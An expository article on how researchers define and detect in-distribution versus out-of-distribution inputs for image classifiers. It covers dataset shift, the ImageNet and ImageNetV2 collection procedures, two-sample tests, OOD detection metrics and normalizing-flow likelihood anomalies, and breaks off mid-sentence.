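# What counts as in-distribution for image models

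## What a training distribution is and why images make it hard to specify

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Engineers build one by fitting a model with millions of adjustable numbers to a collection of labelled photographs, then measure how often it is right on photographs kept out of training. Claims about the model's reliability are usually limited to inputs like those in its training, which are called *in distribution* (ID). Other inputs are *out of distribution* (OOD), and the measurements don't show how well the model handles them. This limit can be stated exactly in mathematics, but applying it to photographs requires a probability distribution that nobody has written down. Researchers therefore use substitutes, which often disagree about the same picture. These include statistical difference between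 datasets, probability density, geometric region, object class, similarity to web-scale training data, and the model's own errors or intended use.

### Samples, distributions and independent draws

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, or to every region of outcomes when there are too many to list. A sample is a finite collection of outcomes drawn from the distribution. For a die, the distribution is six probabilities, which you can estimate by rolling the die many times and counting how often each face comes up. In image classification, an outcome is a pair (x, y), where x is the list of pixel values and y is the correct label. The *training distribution* is the distribution that researchers assume the training pairs came from, although they observe only the pairs themselves.

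The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out the usual assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are all drawn from the same underlying distribution and the draws are independent of one another. An i.i.d. sample of voters, for example, would be names picked uniformly at random from the complete electoral roll. With photographs, both parts of the assumption can easily fail. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), an introduction to neural networks, gives the example of car pictures, which may satisfy the assumption if they come from a short span of time but not if they span several decades, because cars have changed. Independence can fail when one person uploads forty pictures of the same dog in an afternoon, since those pictures hold far less information than pictures of forty different dogs.

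The assumption matters because it turns a measurement into a forecast. Write D for the distribution and f for the classifier. The quantity of interest is the population loss L_D(f), the probability that f mislabels a new pair from D. Nobody can compute it without knowing D, so researchers take a test set S and compute

L_S(f) = (number of errors on S) / (number of examples in S).

If the test pairs are independent draws from D, and nobody used them to build or tune f, the two numbers will be close. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) put the 95% confidence interval at ±1 percentage point or less for a test set of 10,000 images. They say that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on using L_S to estimate performance on future examples.

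Safety arguments rely on the same inference. The claim that a camera system misses one pedestrian in a thousand is a claim about L_D, inferred from L_S, and it holds for a street only if pictures from that street are further draws from D. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, warned that a model trained on one distribution and deployed on another may perform badly while remaining highly confident. Even when the pictures are draws from D, the error rate is only an average. A classifier with a 1% error rate under D could be wrong every time on a rare kind of picture that makes up 1% of D.

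### How training and use can differ

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the same idea in the literature under names as various as "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They recommended *dataset shift* for every case in which the joint distributions differ:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y).

Here "test" means the environment where the model will be used. A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y), and each standard kind of shift changes one factor of a factorization and leaves the other fixed.

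*Covariate shift* means that the distribution of images changes between training and testing, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but the correct label for any given image stays the same, P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) illustrates this with training photographs of a dog sitting in front of grass and a later photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

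*Label shift*, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, means that P_train(y) ≠ P_test(y) while P_train(x | y) = P_test(x | y). The classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. For an example with images, suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of huskies and wolves, then used in a reserve with nine wolves to every husky. It receives a murky picture of a kind that huskies produce twice as often as wolves do. Under the training proportions, the animal is a husky with probability 2/3. In the reserve, the odds of a husky are 2 to 9, so the probability falls to about 18% and the best answer changes to wolf.

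*Concept shift* means that P_train(x) = P_test(x) while P_train(y | x) ≠ P_test(y | x). The distribution of images stays the same but their correct labels change, for example if the reserve's managers decided to count wolf-dog crosses as wolves. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also define a version in which P(y) stays fixed and P(x | y) changes. They set aside cases in which both factors change at once, which they considered rarer and, when they wrote, impossible to solve.

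Researchers still don't agree on terms. Tamang and colleagues use both "concept shift" and "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, and they let P(x) change as well. More often, *semantic shift* means only that inputs appear whose true class is not among those the model learned.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, as a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift for problems in which the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. Photographs fit neither description well. The makers of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most work in this field relies, searched for pictures using the name of a class and then asked people to confirm that the pictures matched it, so the label came both before and after the picture. *Invariance assumptions for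 class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Naming the kind of shift therefore partly involves assuming something about how the pictures arose.

### The distribution behind ImageNet

Classifiers commonly take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256^150,528 possible inputs, or about 10^362,507. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 training images. Counting outcomes, which works for the die, doesn't work with so few images and so many possible inputs. It wouldn't work even for thumbnails of 8 by 8 pixels, each either black or white, which have 2^64 possible patterns, about 14 trillion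 for every training image.

Nearly all of the 10^362,507 settings are static that no camera would produce, so the figure greatly overstates the variety of real photographs, by an unknown margin. Still, with so many possible images, any estimate of the distribution must rely on assumptions about which unseen pictures resemble the seen ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates the difficulty by noting that imagining a probability density over images labelled "cat" seems no easier than deciding whether an image contains a cat. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) goes further in discussing generative AI, calling the notion of testing whether two distributions are equal "arguably vacuous" when the input and output spaces are so vast. This seems too strong for photographs, because two samples can differ detectably even when nobody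 has a formula for either distribution.

ImageNet does have a collection procedure. Its makers took class names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and chose 1,000 of them for the challenge, including 120 breeds of dog. They sent the names to several image search engines. Since each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand results per query, they added words from parent concepts ("whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" beside "whippet") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each candidate image showed the class, with more votes for classes on which people tended to disagree. The resulting labels are accurate. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors.

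Calling these photographs draws from D means imagining that we could run the whole procedure again, with the same photographers, search rankings and voters, and get different pictures. No one has defined that imaginary repetition. The textbook calls the joint distribution "a theoretical construct". Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure as faithfully as they could and saw accuracy fall by 11 to 14 percentage points. They concede that they lack a precise definition of either the old distribution or the new one.

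Even ImageNet's official held-out images don't meet the strict definition of in-distribution. The challenge organisers took the training images from the existing ImageNet, collected more images using the same strategy, and randomly split only the new images into validation and test sets. The validation set has exactly 50 images of each class, while the training set has between 732 and 1,300. The rarest class therefore makes up 0.057% of the training images but 0.1% of the validation images. Under the formula P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y), this difference counts as dataset shift, specifically label shift. Researchers still treat the validation set as the standard example of in-distribution data. In practice, "the same distribution" means "close enough", and the definition doesn't provide a way to measure how close that is.

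In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that true data-generating distributions do not exist, and that what people call the true distribution depends on which population they have tacitly chosen. They tested this on income predictions from US census data, training one set of models on the latest year and another on the latest four years. With well-tuned models, around 10% of the predictions for the following year differed by at least 10% between the two sets. The choice of population therefore mattered a good deal for some people's predictions, though it hardly changed overall accuracy.

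Their alternative starts from a finite population, like balls in an urn. Take l + k labelled examples and draw l of them for training without replacement, with k at least as large as l. Let h be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, a standard measure of how flexible the family is. Provided that l > 2/ε, the share of all possible draws in which some classifier's error on the training examples differs by more than ε from its error on the remaining k is below

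9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l / 4).

For a fixed h, the exponential shrinks faster than the first part grows as l increases, so nearly every draw is representative when l is large. This bound has almost the same form as the classical guarantee, but it only counts draws and doesn't involve a distribution. Like the classical guarantee, it is of no practical use for networks with millions of weights, because h is too large.

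Höltgen and Williamson limit their advice to predictions about people, and they grant that a distribution can be a useful idealisation for stable devices such as roulette wheels. Photographs on the web seem more like census data than roulette spins, since which photographs are there depends on the year, the platform and who owns a camera. If that is right, an image can be "in distribution" only if it belongs to a population that somebody has specified. ImageNet's makers specified classes and a procedure for collecting images, but not a population.

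### One image or many

It is much harder to tell whether a *single* image came from the training distribution than whether a *set* of images did. Similarly, 700 heads in 1,000 tosses are strong evidence that a coin is unfair, but one head is almost no evidence. Ten thousand out-of-focus photographs are plainly not a random draw from ImageNet, but any one of them might be, because people do upload out-of-focus photographs. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) treats both questions as one problem, which is to decide whether new inputs x̃₁, …, x̃_n are likely to come from the same distribution as a curated collection x₁, …, x_m. The case n = 1 is the hardest, and most recent work is about that case.

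Many distributions could have produced any given image. The same photograph of a terrier could appear in ImageNet, in a shelter's records or in a collection of pictures taken at dusk. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) models inputs as draws from a mixture, (1 − α)D_in + αD_out, where α is the share of OOD inputs. Each input has a hidden tag that records which of the two distributions produced it, and the detector has to predict that tag. If both distributions can produce the terrier photograph, the same pixels can have either tag, so no rule based only on pixels can classify the photograph correctly every time.

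*TSRE* (2025) describes detection as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution, and the detector rejects that hypothesis if the input falls in a chosen *rejection region*. The choice of region determines which images from the training distribution the detector will wrongly flag as OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes OOD inputs from outliers. An outlier differs greatly from the other data but may still come from a sparse part of the training distribution.

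### How researchers score a detector

*OOD detection* scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. To evaluate a method, researchers pick one dataset to stand for ID and another for OOD, and report how well the scores separate them. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define the two usual measures in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a detector to pick out dogs by how far the network's internal features for them lay from those of the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537, only slightly better than guessing, because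 the network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

The *false-positive rate at 95% recall* is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Liang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and used crops from another photograph collection as OOD. The existing baseline, which uses the network's highest class probability as the score, accepted 34.7% of the OOD images. Their method, ODIN, which rescales the network's outputs and slightly adjusts the pixels before scoring, accepted 4.3%. The baseline's AUROC on this test was 0.953, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still accept a third of OOD images at this threshold.

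Both measures also depend on which dataset is used as OOD. With the same type of network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ODIN's false-positive rate ranged from 0.2% on random noise to 49.5% on a set of scene photographs, after Liang and colleagues had tuned the method on 1,000 images from each OOD set. The share of incoming images that are OOD also affects how many alarms are false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming images are OOD and the detector achieves the 4.3% figure. It will catch about 96 of the 100 OOD images and reject 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so about five in six alarms will be false.

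### Eight example images

The easiest way to see where definitions disagree is to apply them to the same cases. The table describes eight inputs to a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Image | Description | Why its status is open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out dog | A dog photo from ImageNet's validation set | The usual reference case for "in distribution" |
| Re-collected dog | A dog photo that researchers gathered years later by the same recipe | Same procedure, but lower accuracy on such photos |
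| Blurred dog | A validation photo of a dog after software has blurred it | Some genuine photographs are blurred as well |
| Dog sketch | A pencil drawing of a dog | The label still applies, though colour and texture are gone |
| Unlisted animal | A clear photo of an animal outside the 1,000 classes | An ordinary photograph for which every available label is wrong |
| Perturbed dog | A validation photo with an adversarial perturbation, a change too slight for people to notice that makes the model err | To a person it is the held-out dog |
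| Misread dog | An unaltered dog photo that the model gets wrong | Only the model's mistake sets it apart |
| Grey square | An image in which all 150,528 values are the same mid-grey | It shows no object, and no camera fault or editing need explain it |

The formula for dataset shift can't settle these cases, because it compares distributions and each case is a single image. Current papers rely on conventions, which conflict. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) counts ImageNet validation photographs as ID and stylised versions of the same classes, such as a cartoon penguin and a toy cheeseburger, as OOD. The dog sketch would be OOD under this convention. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) uses OOD in "a strictly semantic sense", for visually coherent concepts that are not explicit ImageNet classes. Its examples are microscopy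 images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. Under this convention, the unlisted animal is OOD and the dog sketch is not, but the grey square is hard to classify because it hardly shows a coherent concept.

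## Comparing whole sets of images

Taken literally, the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers data from any distribution other than the training one, however small the difference. By this definition, an image's status depends on its source. A blurred picture of a dog would be in distribution if ImageNet's search queries had returned it, but the same picture would be OOD if software had produced it for a robustness test. Researchers with enough images from each source can test whether the two sets look like draws from the same distribution, even without a formula for either distribution.

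### How a two-sample test works

A *two-sample test* starts from the null hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution, p = q. The tester chooses a number that measures how different the samples look and works out how large it would get by chance if the hypothesis were true. If a number at least as large as the observed one would occur less than, say, 5% of the time by chance, the tester rejects the hypothesis. Good tests have long existed for a single measurement, such as average brightness, but they work poorly on raw images, which contain thousands of numbers each. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore reduced each image to a few numbers first and compared several ways of doing so.

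One of their methods reuses the image classifier. A network with ten classes outputs ten probabilities for every image. For each class, Rabanser and colleagues compared the probabilities for old and new images with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

F_p(z) is the share of old images whose value is at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share for the new images. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so they declared a shift only if at least one test had a p-value of 0.05/10 = 0.005 or lower.

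Another method trains a second network, a *domain classifier*, to tell the two sets apart. The network trains on half of each set, then labels the images in the other halves "old" or "new". If p = q, nothing it learned will carry over to the held-out images, and its number of correct answers will behave like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 200 held-out images, half from each set, 115 correct answers (57.5%) are significant at the 5% level. With 20,000 held-out images, 50.7% is enough for significance at that level.

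The domain classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum for the size of the difference. The *total variation distance* TV(p, q) is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of images. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. When old and new images are equally common, the best possible classifier has accuracy (1 + TV)/2, so any classifier with true accuracy a implies

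TV(p, q) ≥ 2a − 1.

At 50.7%, the minimum is only 0.014. Under the literal definition, any difference, however small, would make the new data OOD.

Rabanser and colleagues tried their tests on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, and applied adversarial perturbations, the kind of change made to the perturbed dog. The method based on the classifier's probabilities worked best overall. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 new images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000, while the domain classifier detected 1%, 21% and 67%. The probability-based method detected adversarial perturbations 43% of the time from 100 images and 90% of the time from 10,000.

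None of these shifts introduced a new class, such as the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the results don't show how well the tests would detect one. The tests also can't determine whether a single image is in-distribution, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. At most, the tests can rank the images that the domain classifier most confidently labels "new", for a person to inspect.

### Differences that do no harm

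MNIST is officially divided into training and test images, which researchers treat as draws from one distribution. Rabanser and colleagues tested that hypothesis and rejected it. Many of the images their domain classifier picked out as most unusual were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly further to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A separate comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The shift made no practical difference to the digit classifier, but under the literal definition MNIST's test set is OOD, as is ImageNet's validation set.

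They found the same with COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. The training images showed the objects from angles of 0° to 175°, and the new images from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't drop.

A significant result is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a shift is harmful. To find out whether it is, Rabanser and colleagues suggest taking the images that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as "new", obtaining correct labels for them, and checking the original classifier's answers against those labels. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. Someone must be able to supply correct labels while the system is in use, which they admit is a strong assumption.

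In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) call a covariate shift harmful if it may weaken a classification model's ability to generalise. Their test trains classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on the new data, then measures how much they disagree. The reasoning appears to be that classifiers that agree on the training images will have little room to disagree on new images that closely resemble them. Widespread disagreement suggests that the training data don't determine how to classify the new images. Counting disagreements doesn't require correct labels, and Ginsberg and colleagues report that the method does especially well compared with earlier ones when few new samples are available.

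### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Domain classifiers can also be used to examine the large image collections that researchers treat as general samples of the visual world. Torralba and Efros introduced this experiment in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a model to identify which of several datasets an image came from, and it did much better than chance. They also found that object recognisers trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

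Datasets have since become much larger and more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with six datasets chosen to make it difficult. Their main test used YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web). They trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each, one image at a time. It classified 84.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With all six datasets, it classified 69.2% correctly, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

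The network might have been picking up traces of file compression or colour processing. To check, Liu and He degraded both the training and the test images. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% after they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, so technical traces can't explain most of the result. They also drew three random samples from YFCC alone and trained a network to distinguish them. It could memorise the training images when there were few enough, but on new images it did no better than guessing, as expected when samples come from one distribution.

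People found the game hard. Liu and He's 20 volunteers, who all had a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4% after browsing labelled examples for as long as they liked. Some had noticed that DataComp contains many products on white backgrounds, and that YFCC contains many people and landscapes. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traces such differences to how the collections were made. YFCC comes from Flickr, where users upload personal photographs, so it leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting. CC and DataComp come from web pages and contain more advertisements and infographics. DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image, possibly because its makers kept images whose content was close to ImageNet's.

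Liu and He tested all 20 groups of three datasets, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four, with scores from 62.8% to 72.1%, are the groups that contain both DataComp and LAION, another collection drawn from Common Crawl. A network that always recognised the third dataset and guessed between these two would score 66.7%, so it seems that the network could barely tell them apart. Whether an image's origin can be recognised thus depends heavily on the alternatives. The network that scored 84.7% on single images had only to choose among three sources, with a million examples of each, so its score doesn't mean that a network can tell whether a picture belongs to YFCC without those conditions.

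The differences also affect what models learn. Liu and He trained networks without labels on each of the six datasets and measured their loss (lower is better) on all six. The network trained on a given dataset always had the lowest loss on that dataset. For LAION images, the loss was 1.779 after training on LAION, 1.801 after training on DataComp, and 2.764 after training on YFCC. DataComp and YFCC are both "different distributions" from LAION under the literal definition, but training on DataComp worked almost as well as training on LAION, while training on YFCC worked much worse.

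### Collecting ImageNet a second time

These datasets came from different websites and went through different filters, so we would expect some difference between them. Recht and colleagues tried to remove every such difference when they collected their new test set, ImageNetV2. They went to Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, and considered only images uploaded in a similar period. They then gave Mechanical Turk workers the definition of a class and a grid of 48 candidate images, and asked them to select the images that contained the class. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of those workers who selected it, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the class in the image. The grids also included photographs from the original validation set, so the same workers judged both.

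Recht and colleagues matched selection frequencies class by class to make the new set comparable with the old. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. The researchers also built two other test sets from the same candidates using simpler rules.

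| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Sample from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

On the matched set, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, an early neural network for this task, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues split the change in error rate into three parts, where S and D are the original test set and its distribution, and S′ and D′ are the new ones:

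L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The last part is random sampling error, which is too small to matter with 10,000 images. The first part arises because researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same validation images, which can make those scores too high. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if this tuning were the main cause, since they had more of it behind them. New accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored one point higher than another on the old set scored about 1.11 points higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to the middle part, a difference between D and D′. They concede that tuning could still have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

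All three new sets have correct labels and come from the same pool of Flickr pictures, yet average accuracy on them varies by about 14 points. The rule for picking images from the pool can evidently affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. Oddly, though, the matched set was so hard even though its selection frequency was slightly higher than the original's.

### How the matching step made the images harder

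Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an explanation in the matching itself. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency, which is the share of all such workers who would select it. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. If you tossed each coin ten times and kept only the fair coins that landed heads every time, you would keep about 98 out of 100,000. Their results so far would match those of the rigged coins, but if you tossed them again, about half the tosses would come up tails.

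Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many images that people found hard to recognise, because nobody had filtered it yet. Many pool images with an observed frequency of 0.75 had a lower true frequency and scored that high by chance, since only ten workers had judged each one. The original ImageNet images had already been filtered for recognisability, so one with the same score was more likely to have a true frequency of 0.75 or higher. Matching the observed scores therefore paired original images with new ones that were actually harder to recognise.

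Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model. Let the true frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and let those in ImageNet follow a beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and β. If n workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_pool(s),

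where s is the true selection frequency. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is in effect an unfiltered draw from the pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%. It vanishes only as the number of workers grows without limit.

They then measured the frequencies again, with 40 new workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the matched ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both figures probably rose because the new workers were better paid and needed a good record on the site. To rule out these changes as the cause of the gap, Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the original data with only five workers per image. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected under their explanation.

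Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate the models would be if the new images had the same true frequencies as the old. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but this estimate is still affected by some of the same noise. A standard statistical correction, which extrapolates from the effect of leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting an explicit model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points, the figure they prefer. The exact number depends on modelling choices, but even by the crudest of the three estimates, the difference in frequencies explains about half of the drop.

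The correction also weakens Recht and colleagues' case against over-tuning. Each additional point of accuracy on the old set now corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so better models no longer clearly lose less accuracy. Over-tuning or a real difference between the photographs could explain some of the remaining 3.6-point gap. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. The original images had passed inspection under both the old and new standards, while the re-collected images were inspected only under the new ones.

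### Whether the same recipe gives the same distribution

Even so, ImageNetV2, including the re-collected dog, is still OOD under the literal definition. Engstrom and colleagues explain why the new photographs are harder for models, and their measurements confirm that workers select them less often.

The selection procedure also differed slightly. ImageNet's makers kept images that a convincing majority of workers had selected, and Recht and colleagues added a step to match the result to an existing dataset. The original validation photographs had a selection frequency of 71% with one group of workers and 85% with another, so a threshold of "at least 0.7" picks out different pictures depending on who the workers are and how much they are paid. A procedure precise enough to determine a distribution would have to specify the image pool, the workers, their pay and the number of votes per image,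 and probably things that nobody has thought to record.

A safer way to get two samples from one distribution is to collect one large set and split it at random. Recht and colleagues would have preferred a test set that ImageNet's creators had split off and kept hidden for years, but they knew of none. Liu and He's control experiment supports random splitting, since their network couldn't tell random samples of YFCC apart. But a model's users can't get next year's images by splitting last year's collection. Under the literal definition, almost everything they encounter will count as OOD if they test enough images.

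### Four kinds of OOD data

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this standard definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They argue that researchers use the term "OOD" ambiguously, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. The experiments above illustrate this risk. A method that copes with rotated digits and one that copes with a new set of Flickr photographs could both be described as handling OOD data, but success on one kind of data gives little reason to expect success on the other.

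Farquhar and Gal instead propose four meaningful types: *transformed*, *related*, *complement* and *synthetic* distributions. Going by the names, the example images can illustrate each type, though they are not Farquhar and Gal's own. The blurred dog would belong to a transformed distribution, because someone applied a fixed operation to images from the original distribution. The re-collected dog would belong to a related distribution, which has the same classes and a similar origin, but no formula turns one set into the other. The unlisted animal would come from a complement distribution, which covers what the training classes leave out. The grey square would come from a synthetic distribution, since a program can produce it without starting from a photograph.

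Some of the other images are harder to categorize. The dog sketch seems closest to a related distribution, but if software had traced it from a validation photograph, it would be a transformed image. The perturbed dog is also a transformed image, but the transformation depends on the model under attack.

The misread dog is the most awkward case for the literal definition. Suppose it comes from ImageNet's validation set, and someone collects all the validation photographs that a particular model gets wrong. This collection has a different distribution from the full set because the model makes more errors on some kinds of picture than on others. The same photograph is therefore OOD as a member of the collection, but as much in distribution as the held-out dog when considered as a member of the validation set.

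## Judging an image by its probability density

A probability density gives a number for every possible image, so it can be used to judge a single photograph, which comparing collections can't do. A simple rule is to fit a generative model to the training images, compute the density it gives a new image, and call the image out-of-distribution (OOD) if that density falls below a threshold. A classifier was probably trained on few examples from a region of low density, so it should decline to answer there.

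Training the generative model means choosing the parameters θ that maximize the average of log p(x; θ) over the training images. A density must integrate to 1 over all possible images, so raising it at the training images leaves less probability for other images. It therefore seems reasonable to expect unfamiliar images to have low density, although training does not guarantee this.

### How a normalizing flow computes a likelihood

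A *normalizing flow* is a generative model that gives an exact density. It consists of an invertible function f, which turns an image x of D pixel values into another list z of D numbers. The designers choose a simple distribution for z, usually a standard Gaussian, in which the D numbers are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

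The first term is the Gaussian's log-density at the point f maps the image to. The second measures how much f stretches the space around the image. If f(x) = 2x in one dimension, f maps an interval of width 0.1 to one of width 0.2 that holds the same probability, so the density per unit of x is twice the density per unit of z.

For an arbitrary function of 3,072 pixel values, the determinant would be slow to compute. Flows avoid this by using *coupling layers*. Each layer splits its input into two halves and copies the second half unchanged. It also feeds that half into a neural network, which outputs a scale and a shift for each number in the first half. The layer multiplies each number in the first half by its scale and adds its shift. To undo the layer, you run the same network on the copied half, subtract the shifts and divide by the scales. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms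 of the scales. A flow stacks many such layers and mixes the numbers between them, so that every number gets changed. To generate a new image, you draw z from the Gaussian and run the function in reverse.

### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the rule with a flow called Glow. They trained it on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored images from SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from Google Street View. They report the scores in *bits per dimension*, −log₂ p(x)/D, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a model that spread its probability evenly over all possible images would score 8.

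| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 model | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN test images | 2.389 |
| A constant mid-grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 |

The model gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on. The two test sets differ by 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits in total. A typical house number therefore has a density about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test photograph. The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd images can't explain the average. Constant images had the highest likelihood, which suggests this rule would make the grey square the most in-distribution of the eight example images.

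Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image as hidden variables and reconstructs it from them. It also appeared with other datasets. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, needed 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing images but only 1.833 for MNIST's handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and stopping training earlier wouldn't have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training.

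The effect runs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as expected. Although the flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned house numbers a higher density, none of the samples drawn from it resembled a house number.

Part of the explanation may lie in simple pixel statistics. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density near the average image by a quadratic function. For a flow that stretches space equally everywhere, this gives

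E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR-10[log p] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²).

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels. The α values depend on the flow's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Squares can't be negative, so no choice of weights would give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood under this approximation. SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it, with roughly the same mean but less variation. If so, moving every pixel towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and it did for both datasets. However, the approximation is crude, and it doesn't cover the ordinary version of Glow, in which the amount of stretching differs between images.

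### Why samples avoid the densest point

The combination of high density and no samples looks contradictory, but it occurs even in a standard Gaussian. Take D = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The density at a point z is

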